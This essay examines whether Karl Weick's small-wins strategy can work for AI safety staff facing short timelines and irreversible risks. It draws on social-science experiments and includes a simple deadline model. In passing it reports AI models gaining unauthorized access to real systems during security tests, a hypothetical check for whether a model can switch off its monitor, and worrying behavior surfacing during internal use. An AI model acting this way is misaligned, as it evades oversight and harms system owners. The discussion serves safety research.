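# Do small wins fit AI risks that may be sudden and irreversible?

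## The small-wins strategy, and why AI is a hard case for it

The small-wins strategy is to tackle a large social problem through a series of modest changes, each completed and put into effect. Community organizers, regulators and employees with a cause have all used it. Some safety staff at artificial intelligence (AI) companies work this way too. They stay at their companies, avoid public confrontation, and try to make the technology less dangerous by getting a test added or a reporting rule changed. But some of them expect AI systems to become powerful enough within a few years to do irreparable harm. Can modest changes that add up over time protect against a danger that may arrive quickly and allow no second attempt?

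### Weick's argument

The organizational psychologist Karl Weick, in *Small Wins* (1984), defined a small win as "a concrete, complete, implemented outcome of moderate importance". This excludes a manager's promise to consider a change, which is not implemented, and a reform that does nothing until three others follow it, which is not complete. To illustrate size, Weick borrowed an example from Charles Lindblom, the political scientist who described policymaking as a series of small departures from the status quo (incrementalism). Raising a central bank's discount rate is a small change, deciding to control the money supply through that rate is a larger one, founding the central bank is larger still, and abolishing money would be the largest.

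Weick argues for thinking small because people who look at a problem at full scale can't see where to start, and strong emotion makes it still harder to think clearly about a difficult task. For example, a city with soaring crime hires more police, which takes money from schools and job training, which leads to more poverty and more crime. Weick advises people to choose a part of the problem they can handle with the skills they already have, and finish it. One such win may look trivial, but several form a pattern, which Weick expected to attract allies, deter opponents and reduce resistance to the next proposal. Failures stay small too, so people who fail once do not give up on the cause.

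Weick wrote that small wins are usually "scattered" and have in common only that they move in the same general direction, or away from the same bad condition. The next problem that people can solve is seldom the next logical step. Each win also changes the conditions for the next attempt, so nobody can plan the series in advance, and it looks like orderly progress only in retrospect. For many causes this hardly matters, since an office can get its recycling bins before or after its low-energy bulbs. It matters a good deal if a danger calls for particular safeguards by a particular date, because people who pursue whatever they can win now may not get the safeguards they need in time.

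### A regulator and a library catalogue

Two of Weick's examples show the strategy at work, and later histories complicate both of them.

William Ruckelshaus became the first head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in December 1970, with a mandate to clean up everything. In the version that Weick took from an unpublished manuscript by the management writer Tom Peters, Ruckelshaus narrowed the job to water pollution, dug out an obscure 80-year-old law, and announced five lawsuits against major cities on the agency's first day. He left air pollution, which was more visible, for later. The agency's own histories are less dramatic. According to Williams (1993), in *The Guardian*, an EPA publication, Ruckelshaus made the announcement seven days after taking over, and Atlanta, Detroit and Cleveland received formal notices to stop violating water standards within 180 days. Wisman (1985),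 in *EPA History (1970-1985)*, also describes a warning, with a federal suit as a possible next step. The first-person account in EPA's *Environmental Regulation* does mention suits against the same three cities, and gives the new agency's need to establish its credibility as the motive.

The main point of the example still holds after these corrections. Ruckelshaus made a narrow, quick and visible start, and heavier enforcement followed. Williams counts 152 pollution cases, most of them about water, that the agency referred to the Justice Department in its first year. It is harder to say how much of that enforcement the opening move caused. Ruckelshaus had strong public support, and he turned to the courts partly because milder methods soon proved inadequate for the scale of the pollution.

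In the other example, the Task Force on Gay Liberation, a group within the American Library Association, persuaded the Library of Congress to change how it classified books on homosexuality. Until 1972 the Library, whose system most American libraries use, had put them under abnormal sexual relations. Weick liked the case because a change to catalogue numbers seemed too dull to provoke a fight, yet it drew attention and attracted allies.

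*Let's Not Homosexualize the Library Stacks* (Adler, 2015) traces the episode through the letters. Fifty librarians came to the task force's first meeting in 1970. The next year, two of them criticized the library's headings at a conference panel, and Sanford Berman, a cataloguer outside the group, published a book that specified which cross-references to delete. In 1972 the library stopped listing homosexuality under "Sexual perversion", before the American Psychiatric Association removed it from its list of disorders. It also conceded that the group was right about the library's treatment of books on the gay liberation movement, in a letter reproduced in the University of Illinois Library's *Lots of Love (of both the revolutionary and non-revolutionary kind)*.

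But in the printed shelving scheme, the change only removed an indentation, and the books stayed where they were. Seventeen years later, in 1989, the win still stood, but part of the problem remained. A reader at the University of Washington found works on gay men and lesbians next to works on child molestation and complained. An official at the Library of Congress answered that the arrangement was an accident of classification.

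Neither example involves an employee quietly pushing for change from below. Ruckelshaus ran his agency and could use federal law, and the librarians were petitioning an institution that did not employ them. Other researchers extended the strategy to the ordinary workplace.

### Tempered radicals

Meyerson and Scully (1995), in *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change*, used the term "tempered radicals" for people who are committed both to their organization and to a cause at odds with its dominant culture. Their short guide for practitioners, *Tempered Radicalism*, explains the pun: such people are moderate, they have a temper, and they have become stronger, like metal that has been heated and cooled. The guide lists small wins as its first strategy and quotes Weick's definition. One of its examples is a researcher at a Dutch institute whose bosses asked her, for the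 third year running, to be rapporteur at the annual meeting, a thankless job. She declined, offered to chair a session instead, and suggested that one of the newly recruited men might learn a lot from being rapporteur.

*The Tempered Radicals* (Meyerson, 2004) describes 30 early interviews by Meyerson and Scully with people ranging from neurosurgeons to secretaries. From 1995, Meyerson interviewed 182 people in three companies and 56 other professionals who considered themselves change agents. Such interviews show well how these people operate, but they are weak evidence of how often the approach works, particularly when the interviewees call themselves change agents.

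One activist got her company to put recycling bins under desks, then a bottle bank in the parking lot, then fair-trade coffee. A department manager insisted on taking the Jewish holidays off. His colleagues copied him as they rose through the company, which eventually adopted a policy that made room for such observances. At Hewlett-Packard, the executive team turned down benefits for the partners of gay employees after staff had argued for them for a decade. Barbara Waugh, a personnel director, collected employees' stories and made them into a 25-minute play. Staff performed it 60 times in six months, and the company reversed its decision. Cases like this one led Meyerson to add the qualification that people do better acting together than alone when the target is large and specific, such as a major company policy.

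None of these people was trying to prevent a sudden catastrophe. Rick Fox, who managed operations on an oil platform in the Gulf of Mexico, came closest to physical danger, and the first of the five goals he and his team agreed on was that no one gets hurt. But he was changing the habits of one workplace over months and years, and he had many chances to see what worked. Hewlett-Packard's refusal harmed the employees who went without benefits, but the company could still reverse that decision.

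### What a small win looks like at an AI company

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Their safety staff test new models for dangerous abilities and for signs of misalignment, a tendency to pursue aims the developers did not intend. Others study how to train models that behave as intended, write the rules for what must happen before a release, or guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. The career guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company* recommends such jobs, even at a company whose overall effect may be harmful, because they bear on some of the largest sources of catastrophic risk. In *Ten people on the inside*, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that as few as ten thoughtful staff with a minimal budget could substantially reduce the risk their company poses.

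Anthropic's (2023) log of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk, contains several changes from 2026 that fit Weick's definition. In February the company published a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. In March it posted a policy that gives staff more channels for reporting breaches of the rules and a way to ask informally whether something is a breach. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports. An outsider cannot tell from the log whether employees fought for these changes or executives ordered them.

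The risk reports are the best example, because one led to another. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a trial run on the models of summer 2025. Anthropic then promised a report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026 it issued a wider Risk Report, the first under a rewritten policy. The evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed that report's section on automated research and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. There have also been effects beyond the companies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts safety policies like Anthropic's among the foundations of AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

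An added test can also be a small win. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review of its model Claude Mythos Preview before letting staff use it widely. The Institute for Security and Technology points out in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the most worrying behavior emerged only later, during monitored use inside the company. The review was a real, completed step, but it was too short to catch that behavior.

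The reports raise a similar doubt, because publishing an estimate of a risk does not reduce the risk, though it may help others to do so. In August 2026 the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", and it was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). By then some staff had turned to a more public method. MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) records 1,134 signatories from four companies on a July letter asking the US for a way to pace AI.

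### Short timelines, capability jumps and irreversible decisions

A risk can be fast, surprising or permanent without being the other two, but people who doubt that small wins suit AI tend to conflate these properties.

A timeline is an estimate of how long it will be until AI reaches a stated level of capability. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has put the chance of AI systems that can do research and development entirely on their own by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026). This is one person's forecast, but if it is right, safety staff had about two and a half years from the May 2026 report, whereas Hewlett-Packard's employees had already spent ten years when their executives said no. A short timeline need not involve any surprise or lasting damage. Suppose a company will release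 a translation system in three months that improves on the last one by the usual amount, and can withdraw it if it works badly. Staff have little time to prepare, but inadequate preparation would not do much harm.

A capability jump is a rise in capability much larger than the preceding trend would predict. Claude Mythos Preview may be an instance. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that it broadly outperformed a model only two months older, and that Anthropic called it "strikingly capable" at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. A wide gap between two models is not enough to establish a jump, since the trend may already have been steep. Anthropic kept the model from general release, which left the decision about releasing it open. A jump can also come late, for example after twenty years of slow improvement.

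Much of the worry about jumps comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then speed up further research. Anthropic Institute's *When AI builds itself* reports that by 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and systems, and the average engineer produced about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier. Quantity of code is a crude measure of research, and a closed loop would require AI to choose and judge the experiments as well as program them. Such a loop would both shorten timelines and make jumps more likely, so short timelines and jumps can easily occur together, even though they are different things. Anthropic has written that slowing the technology, if possible, would "likely be a good thing", a line that Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic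 is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* quotes with approval.

A decision is irreversible when nothing anyone does later can restore the options it closed off. If a company posts a model's weights online, strangers can copy them within hours, and the company cannot recall the copies. This is true however long the model took to build and whether or not its abilities surprised the engineers. Permanent losses can also be slow, as when a species dwindles for a century before dying out. And sudden problems can be reparable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts the company's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. Engineers can correct a faulty setup, and the owner of a breached system can usually secure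 and restore it.

Small wins can probably work against a risk that has only one of these properties. If time is short but mistakes can be repaired, people can finish the work afterwards. If a loss is permanent but decades away, there is time for many wins, even in a haphazard order. The hard case is a risk that is near, sudden and irreversible. Weick recommended small attempts partly because "the costs of failure are small", and that remains true of the attempt itself. An employee who argues for a longer safety test and loses can argue again at the next release. But in the hard case, the problem that the longer test would have caught does irreversible harm before then.

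## How one win is supposed to lead to the next

Small wins can deal with a large danger only if they add up, and Weick expected each one to make the next easier. Suppose a few researchers at an AI company fear that a future model could escape human control. They can't solve that whole problem, so they start with a piece they can handle and check whether the company's next model can switch off the software that monitors it. They find a flaw. People on other teams hear about it, one of them offers to help, and a manager gives the group more computing time. The head of product, who had expected weeks of delay, sees that the check took two days and stops objecting. The researchers then ask for something slightly larger, that the company not release any model that fails the check.

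Weick gives reasons to expect one win to lead to another. New allies bring new solutions, opponents change their habits, and resources flow toward people who have won before. Opponents may not notice a small win, since they tend to assume that big effects need big causes. Anyone who loses a small dispute also has little reason to start a large one.

But in some of Weick's own examples, small wins accumulated without making a larger one any easier. The Pittsburgh Steelers, an American football team, had won 88 games and lost 27 under their coach, but two-thirds of those wins came against teams with losing records. They won 59 of 60 games against those teams and only 29 of 55 against teams with winning records. Feminists had more success in removing sexist words from English than in passing the Equal Rights Amendment to the US Constitution, which failed in 1982 when its deadline passed before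 enough states had ratified it.

### Arousal and the Yerkes-Dodson law

The first step in the sequence, making the problem smaller, is based on a claim about arousal, which is how mentally and physically activated a person is. Weick argues that calling a problem serious raises arousal. Highly aroused people notice fewer details, lose their most recently learned skills first, and treat new situations as if they were familiar. A frightened safety researcher might rerun the test that worked on the last model and miss the signs that this one is different.

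This rests on the Yerkes-Dodson law. EBSCO's *Optimal arousal theory* describes the better-known part of the law, that performance improves as arousal rises, up to a point, and then declines. Weick relies just as much on the other part, that the best level of arousal is lower for difficult tasks than for easy ones.

The law comes from a 1908 experiment in which the psychologists Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to enter a white box and avoid a black one, giving them an electric shock when they chose wrongly. They varied the strength of the shock and changed the lighting to make the boxes easier or harder to tell apart. Stronger shocks made the mice learn faster when the difference was obvious, but a moderate shock worked best when it was subtle. The best strength fell as the task became more difficult.

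This is weak evidence for a law about human thinking. Yerkes and Dodson tested only a handful of mice at each combination of shock and difficulty, and they measured how quickly the mice learned, not how aroused they were. *Yerkes-Dodson: A Law for All Seasons* (1994), by the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen, traces how later researchers restated the result as a law about motivation, arousal, anxiety or stress. Neiss objected in *Reconceptualizing Arousal* (1988) that the curve can explain almost any result, because researchers can say that people who did badly under pressure had passed their peak and that people who did well had not.

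Weick himself noted that research gave only mixed support to the idea that arousal narrows attention, and he asked in his conclusion whether the concept of arousal was necessary. Someone might choose a smaller problem simply by reasoning that they can't cure cancer, so they will make dying patients more comfortable. If that is the real explanation, choosing a manageable piece of a problem still makes sense, but there is much less reason to play down how serious the whole problem is.

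Weick's argument also has exceptions. High arousal can help people who have already decided what to do and practiced it thoroughly. If a company's security staff have rehearsed their response to the theft of a model's weights, a sense of emergency may speed them up. Researchers trying to work out why a model lied to its users have no such routine. Weick's rule is that people who cope well with high arousal should "go for big wins", and everyone else should try for small ones. His advice to think small therefore depends on the person as well as the problem. Some safety staff have thought about human extinction for years and can discuss it calmly. By this rule, they should aim for bigger wins than adding one more test.

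Arousal can also be too low, as when people feel powerless and stop trying. The community organizer Saul Alinsky once persuaded a demoralized neighborhood group to picket for the return of infant medical care, knowing that the authorities would grant it if anyone asked. The group got what it demanded, and its morale recovered. But since nobody opposed the demand, the success didn't show whether the group could win a harder one.

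### Small tasks and small risks

Weick recommends calling a situation "a mere problem", which is awkward advice for someone who thinks AI could kill everyone. Colleagues rely on what safety staff tell them, so if researchers describe a possible loss of control as a minor technical issue, a manager may give them two days before a release when they need two months. Weick accepts that being naive "probably does have a grain of denial embedded in it", and defends it by arguing that denial can calm people enough to think. But a manager deciding how much time to allow needs an accurate idea of the danger, and denial makes that harder to get.

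Alcoholics Anonymous, another of Weick's examples, asks members not to drink for the next 24 hours, which is far easier than promising never to drink again. Lifelong abstinence is still the goal, and members don't have to believe that alcoholism is a minor problem. Safety staff can likewise say that a test will take two days and that it is one of many the company would need before it could trust the model.

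Some evidence suggests that talking frankly about extinction fails to move the public. Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a randomized trial by Social Change Lab with 3,467 British adults. On an index of how willing people were to act after reading about a harm, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14.

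These results fit Weick's view that people do more about problems of a manageable size. But the researchers measured willingness to act, so the results don't show that fear of extinction makes anyone think badly. People who act on a smaller harm may also be solving a different problem. A town that blocks a data center protects its water supply, but AI companies can build elsewhere, and their models are no easier to control. The forum post expresses the hope that people who come to AI through a nearby harm will go on to care about the larger dangers. This is possible, but neither message test followed people for long enough to find out. The post also mentions experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the US and Britain, in which reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms. Being frank about the largest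 risk therefore need not reduce concern about the others.

### Evidence for momentum

To support the claim that one small step leads to another, Weick cites the foot-in-the-door experiments, in which people who had agreed to a small request became more likely to agree to a large one. For *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked them eight questions about the soaps they used. Three days later they called again and asked each woman to let five or six men into her home for two hours to go through her cupboards and list all her household products. Of the women who had answered the soap questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of women who received only the large request.

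In a second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked residents to display a small sign or sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, someone else asked these residents, and others who had received no earlier request, to put a large, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn. Of those with no earlier request, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those first asked to display a small sign about safe driving. Even among those first asked to sign a petition about California's beauty, 47% agreed.

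Both experiments measured whether one person would agree to a second request, days or weeks after the first. Nobody was campaigning against the lawn sign, and no committee had to approve it. The effect is also less dependable than it appeared in the original experiments. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman and colleagues, 1983) pooled the later experiments and found a small average effect, and nearly half showed no effect or the reverse. At an AI company, the most one could hope for is that an executive who has approved one safety test comes to see herself as someone who supports such tests, which won't help much if another executive decides on the next one.

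The best-known evidence about momentum at work comes from Teresa Amabile and Steven Kramer's diary study, which they describe in *The Progress Principle* (2011). Each working day, 238 people on 26 project teams at seven companies answered questions about their mood and motivation and described an event that stood out. They produced nearly 12,000 entries. Progress occurred on 76% of the days when people were in their best moods and 25% of the days when they were in their worst. Setbacks occurred on 13% of the best-mood days and 67% of the worst. Good moods may have caused some of the progress, since people in a good mood probably get more done.

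Mind Tools' *Amabile and Kramer's Progress Theory* gives the usual practical advice that managers should help people recognize small wins and should set clear goals, because people who don't know what they are aiming for are unlikely to see small tasks as wins. But the diaries recorded how people felt about their work, and people can feel good about progress in a useless direction. A safety team could feel good about finishing one evaluation after another while its company's models became more dangerous.

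A series of small wins can also run out. Weick cites an economic history of five DuPont factories that made rayon, a textile fiber. At four of them, minor changes such as the introduction of forklift trucks produced at least 79% of the savings from new techniques. But ten to fifteen years after a major change, almost no useful minor changes were left. Weick allowed that the minor changes may have depended on the major one before them. If the same is true of AI safety, staff may keep improving their tests for years within one method of monitoring models, and then need a new method to make further progress.

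### How small wins spread

Termeer and Dewulf (2018), in *A small wins framework*, studied how a local change becomes a widespread one, whereas Freedman and Fraser studied individuals, and Amabile and Kramer studied how people felt at work. They write about "wicked" problems, such as making farming sustainable, which have no final solution and for which more effort might always produce a better answer. Policymakers who judge themselves against a complete solution will always seem to be failing. Termeer and Dewulf propose that they set an ambitious goal, look for small wins that already move toward it, and then strengthen whatever helps those wins grow.

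Termeer and Dewulf define a small win more strictly than Weick does. It has to change existing practice in depth, which excludes the easy gains that managers call quick wins. They describe six ways in which one win can lead to more. Visible results give people energy for the next step, and people learn by doing. Money and talent go to projects that seem to be succeeding. Others copy the idea or connect it with work on other problems, and in time the new practice becomes robust enough to survive without special protection.

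One of Termeer's favorite examples is the Dutch poultry farmer Ruud Zanders. According to Resource (2026), the magazine of Wageningen University, he decided to treat his laying hens better and feed them only leftovers from other food production. His concept, Kipster, now has imitators abroad. Researchers who study such cases distinguish between a win that spreads to more places, one that deepens into a more radical change, and one that broadens to related problems. For AI, a test for dangerous behavior would spread if other companies adopted it, deepen if it became a condition of release, and broaden if companies applied the same standard to the security of model weights. Company safety policies have already spread into law.

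The framework describes how small wins can grow, but not how often they do. *Small Wins in Practice* applied it to 16 food projects in 13 European cities and found signs of all six mechanisms in interviews with people who worked on the projects. These signs indicate only a capacity for larger change, and they come from people with a stake in the projects. Research published in 2022 on regional policy found that the mechanisms reinforced each other locally but were generally too weak to transform existing practice, because they had too little government support. AI safety staff may face the same limit if a test that every researcher likes never becomes a release rule because the board has not asked for one.

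### When a small measure takes the place of a large one

A small win can also make a larger one less likely. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested this in six experiments published in 2019. Participants imagined that they were policymakers. The large measure was a carbon tax of $40 per ton, and the small one was a nudge in which electricity providers would put customers on a renewable-energy plan unless they opted out. Support for the tax was 70% when participants could only accept or reject it, but fell to 55% when they could also choose the nudge, even though they could choose both.

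In another experiment, the researchers stressed how much the tax would raise prices. The green nudge cut support for the tax from 45% to 26%. A nudge toward retirement saving left support at 44%, so people were not just reluctant to approve two policies at once. They seem to have treated the green nudge as a cheaper way of dealing with the same problem. Support also depended on the order of the questions. When participants decided on the tax first, 61% supported it, compared with 43% when they decided on the nudge first. Alumni of a public policy school, more than half of whom had worked on policy, showed a similar drop, from 76% to 59%. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

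In the last experiment, two kinds of information removed the effect. Support for the tax was 70% when it came first and 60% when the nudge came first. With the nudge first, support was 72% when the researchers explained that the nudge would make little difference to total emissions, and 73% when they pointed out that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes. Telling people how little the nudge would achieve did not noticeably reduce support for it. All these choices were hypothetical. The drop was not statistically significant in four of the comparisons, but the effect was clear across the experiments as a whole.

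Something similar can happen when people think about what they have already done. For *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy when sufficient progress is perceived* (2017), the political scientist Seth Werfel surveyed people in Japan, where a national campaign had encouraged them to save electricity after the Fukushima nuclear accident. According to Kubota's *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (2017), half of about 12,000 respondents received a checklist on which to mark the energy-saving steps they had taken. They were about 13 percent less likely to support a carbon tax than the rest. Werfel then sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it, and support for government action fell most among those who ticked the most boxes. A checklist with only one very easy action had no effect, apparently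 because nobody took it as a sign that they had done enough.

Other researchers have found the effect in some settings and not in others. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes a survey of 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. Those who first read about the importance of individual action were less supportive of climate policy for agriculture than those who did not. But *Moderating spillover* concludes that thinking about one's own green behavior rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Support fell only under particular conditions, one of which was that the policy seemed to put its costs on individuals rather than industry.

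Agreeing to a small sign makes people readier to accept a big one, but approving a small policy makes them less willing to approve a big one. *Subgoals as Substitutes or Complements* (2006), by Ayelet Fishbach, Ravi Dhar and Ying Zhang, offers a way to reconcile these findings. People who take an early success as progress feel entitled to ease off, while those who take it as proof that they care about the overall goal do more. The small sign in Palo Alto did not visibly reduce traffic accidents, so residents could hardly regard it as a solution, but it may have persuaded them that they were people who support safe driving. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support for climate policies*, accordingly advises campaigners to present small actions as steps toward a higher goal.

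### Radical factions and moderate ones

While insiders quietly press a company to change, protesters and former employees may be demanding much more in public. This could make the insiders look reasonable or discredit them by association. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested both possibilities with 2,772 participants. They read about an activist group whose aims and tactics the researchers varied, then about a moderate group whose description was always the same.

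The climate version varied the first group's demands and tactics. The group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. It either held peaceful marches or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. When the first group used violent tactics, average support for the moderate group rose from 69 to 73, and willingness to attend its events or sign its petitions rose from 49 to 53. An experiment on animal rights produced a gain of about the same relative size. The effects were small, and the violent groups themselves lost support. The violence did not change support for the wider cause, such as climate policy.

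Radical tactics increased support for the moderates, but radical aims had no effect in either experiment. Most public critics of AI are peaceful, though some have radical aims, such as an immediate halt to development. If the results carry over to AI, those aims alone will not make quiet insiders more popular with the public. Simpson and colleagues note that participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which may have sharpened the contrast between them.

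This does not justify extreme tactics, which hurt people and can also backfire. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six other experiments, by Willer, Feinberg and Chloe Kovacheff, in which extreme protest made people identify less with the causes behind it. Nonviolent disruption seems to do less damage. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (2026) finds that the British climate group did not turn the public or policymakers against net-zero policies, though its effect on support for the climate movement was ambiguous. All this evidence concerns public opinion, and an executive deciding whether to delay a model must also consider competitors, investors and staff.

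### Building on a safety win at an AI company

Executives at AI companies face much the same choice as the participants who had to choose between a tax and a nudge. The strongest safety measures, such as delaying a release, would cost them a great deal, and a cheaper measure is usually available. The experiments did not involve such executives, so what follows is an extrapolation.

A small win is most likely to displace a larger one if both address the same danger. This could happen with Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview. A longer review would have the same purpose, so an executive could easily conclude that the company had already dealt with the matter. A better channel for reporting rule breaches is a different kind of measure, and it is hard to see how anyone could mistake it for a longer review, just as a retirement plan was no substitute for a carbon tax.

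When the two measures do overlap, staff can say plainly what the small one leaves undone. Each time they report that a model has passed the 24-hour review, they could add that Mythos Preview's most worrying behavior emerged only later. The carbon tax experiments suggest that this would protect support for a longer review and barely reduce support for the short one. Staff would also have to give up part of Weick's advice, because they can't explain what is missing while describing the whole danger as minor.

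They might also do better to raise the larger measure first. In the hypothetical company at the start of this section, the researchers got their two-day check before they proposed that failing it should block a release. By then, executives might have felt that the check was enough. If the researchers had proposed the release rule at the outset, they might have lost that argument and still got the check. But a large demand alerts opponents, whose attention Weick hoped to avoid, and a survey doesn't test for this because its participants have no opponents. So starting with the larger measure is better advice when a sympathetic executive makes the decision than when a hostile one is looking for a reason to refuse both.

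Support for a measure also depends on what people expect to lose by it. Support for the carbon tax recovered when people heard that they might get some of the money back. Much of what an AI company stands to lose from a delay is its position against competitors, and a rule that applied to every company would reduce that loss. The staff who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI asked for something like this. A small win that makes a common rule more practical, such as a test that outsiders can run on any company's models, therefore seems more likely to lead to a larger one than a test that only makes one company look responsible. The company's lobbyists could even cite the second kind of test as evidence that no law is necessary.

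Finally, a win is easier to build on if it commits the company to doing something again. For example, Anthropic has promised a sabotage report for every clearly more capable model, so staff do not have to win the same argument each time. They also get regular chances to ask for more, if timelines leave room for several rounds. Whether they ask depends partly on whether they feel they have already done enough. Werfel warned against applying his results to people who have devoted their lives to a cause, so committed safety staff may be less prone than most to feel this way. Their managers, who agreed to the reports and have many other things to worry about, are probably more prone to it.

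## How fast wins must add up when time is short

Even if each small win makes the next one easier, a series of them takes time. The best-measured example in Weick's article is DuPont's rayon factories. For *The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (1965), the economist Samuel Hollander had free access to thirty years of DuPont's detailed cost data. At the Old Hickory factory, the cost of making a pound of rayon fell by two-thirds, from 53.51 cents in 1929 to 17.55 cents in 1951, or about 5% a year. New techniques produced about three-quarters of the savings, and most of these techniques were minor improvements by people who already knew the process well.

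A decline of 5% a year adds up to a large reduction over two decades, but to only 14% in three years and 40% in ten. DuPont could wait for its savings, because a cent saved in 1951 was still worth having even though the company had gone without it in 1935. A safeguard against an irreversible accident is worth much less if it arrives after the accident.

These minor improvements eventually ran out, and Weick left open whether they had depended on an earlier major change. The newest of the five factories is weak evidence that they did. It made a new product, yarn for tire cord, and minor changes produced only 46% of its savings from new techniques, a much smaller share than at the other four. AI safety is also a new field with few settled methods. People working on it may first need a large win, such as a rule that a failed test blocks a release, before small improvements to the tests help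 much.

### A model with a deadline

A simple model shows how much a deadline matters. Its inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much protection an AI company needs or how much one win adds. Suppose the first win contributes an amount s, and each later win is larger than the one before by a fraction g. After n wins the total is

s((1 + g)^n − 1) / g

Suppose the first win provides 1 unit of protection, each later win provides 10% more than the one before, and 100 units are needed. It would then take 26 wins to reach 100 units, or six and a half years at four wins a year.

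Nobody knows when the danger will arrive, so we model the deadline as random. The simplest choice is an exponential distribution, in which the chance that the deadline falls in the next month stays the same however long people have already waited. If the median is m years, the chance of having more than t years is 2^(−t/m). At four wins a year, the staff have about a 22% chance of finishing in time with a median of 3 years, and 64% with a median of 10 years. At ten wins a year, their chance with the 3-year median rises to 55%. If the wins do not grow, the staff need 100 of them, which takes 25 years at four a year, and their chance with the 3-year median is under 1%.

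Ten wins a year may be realistic for a whole company. Anthropic's log of its safety policy records one change that fits Weick's definition in each of February, March and April 2026. But those changes were modest, and in the model the wins must keep getting bigger, with the 26th nearly eleven times the size of the first. Because the wins grow, most of the protection comes at the end. After three years the staff have made 12 of the 26 wins, but their total is 21 out of 100. How bad that is depends on whether partial protection is worth anything, which the model does not include.

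The result depends heavily on the growth rate. If each win is only 5% larger than the last, the staff need 37 wins and have a 12% chance of beating the 3-year median, compared with 17 wins and a 37% chance if each is 20% larger. Even 10% may be too high, since the evidence for momentum is mixed and a small measure sometimes reduces support for a larger one. The model also counts every win toward the protection needed, whereas Weick expected wins to be scattered. If half of them bring in allies but don't reduce the danger itself, the chance drops from 22% to 16%.

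A bigger first win helps a great deal. If it counts for 5 instead of 1, and each later win is still 10% larger than the one before, the staff need only 12 wins. They finish in three years, which gives them an even chance with the 3-year median. This fits Hollander's findings, in which small improvements did most when they followed a large change. But a first win that large is also harder to get, and staff who spend two years failing to get it have used up most of their time.

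### How much time forecasters expect

Forecasters disagree about how much time is left, partly because they are forecasting different things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks and cost at most five times as much as a person. In April and May 2026, the median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047.

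With that much time, small wins look like a good strategy. A series of 26 wins that began now would end in 2033, six years before the experts give AGI even a one-in-four chance of having arrived. Without any growth, the 100 wins would take until the end of 2051, and the experts' figures imply that the chance of AGI by then is only a little over 40%.

There are two reasons not to rely on those dates. First, the danger could come before the milestone. An AI system that can do AI research might be dangerous while its developer is still using it only internally, even if it can't do other office work, such as accounting, well. Second, forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress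 the most, and AI experts by less. For example, in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would first solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation of the result could take several years. However, most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output yet. Because the institute's definition of AGI covers every kind of office work, that part of their record is some reason to trust the dates.

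People who work at AI companies expect things to move faster. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, put mostly the same questions to US adults and Anthropic's staff. By 2030, 91% of the staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff also think AI will by then be able to do at least four-fifths of their current work, compared with 5% of US workers. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults. Neither question is about catastrophe, and people who build a product may be too optimistic about it. But these are the colleagues safety staff have to persuade, and many of them already expect great changes within four years. If the deadline were the end of 2030, four wins a year would produce 16 wins and a total of 36 out of 100.

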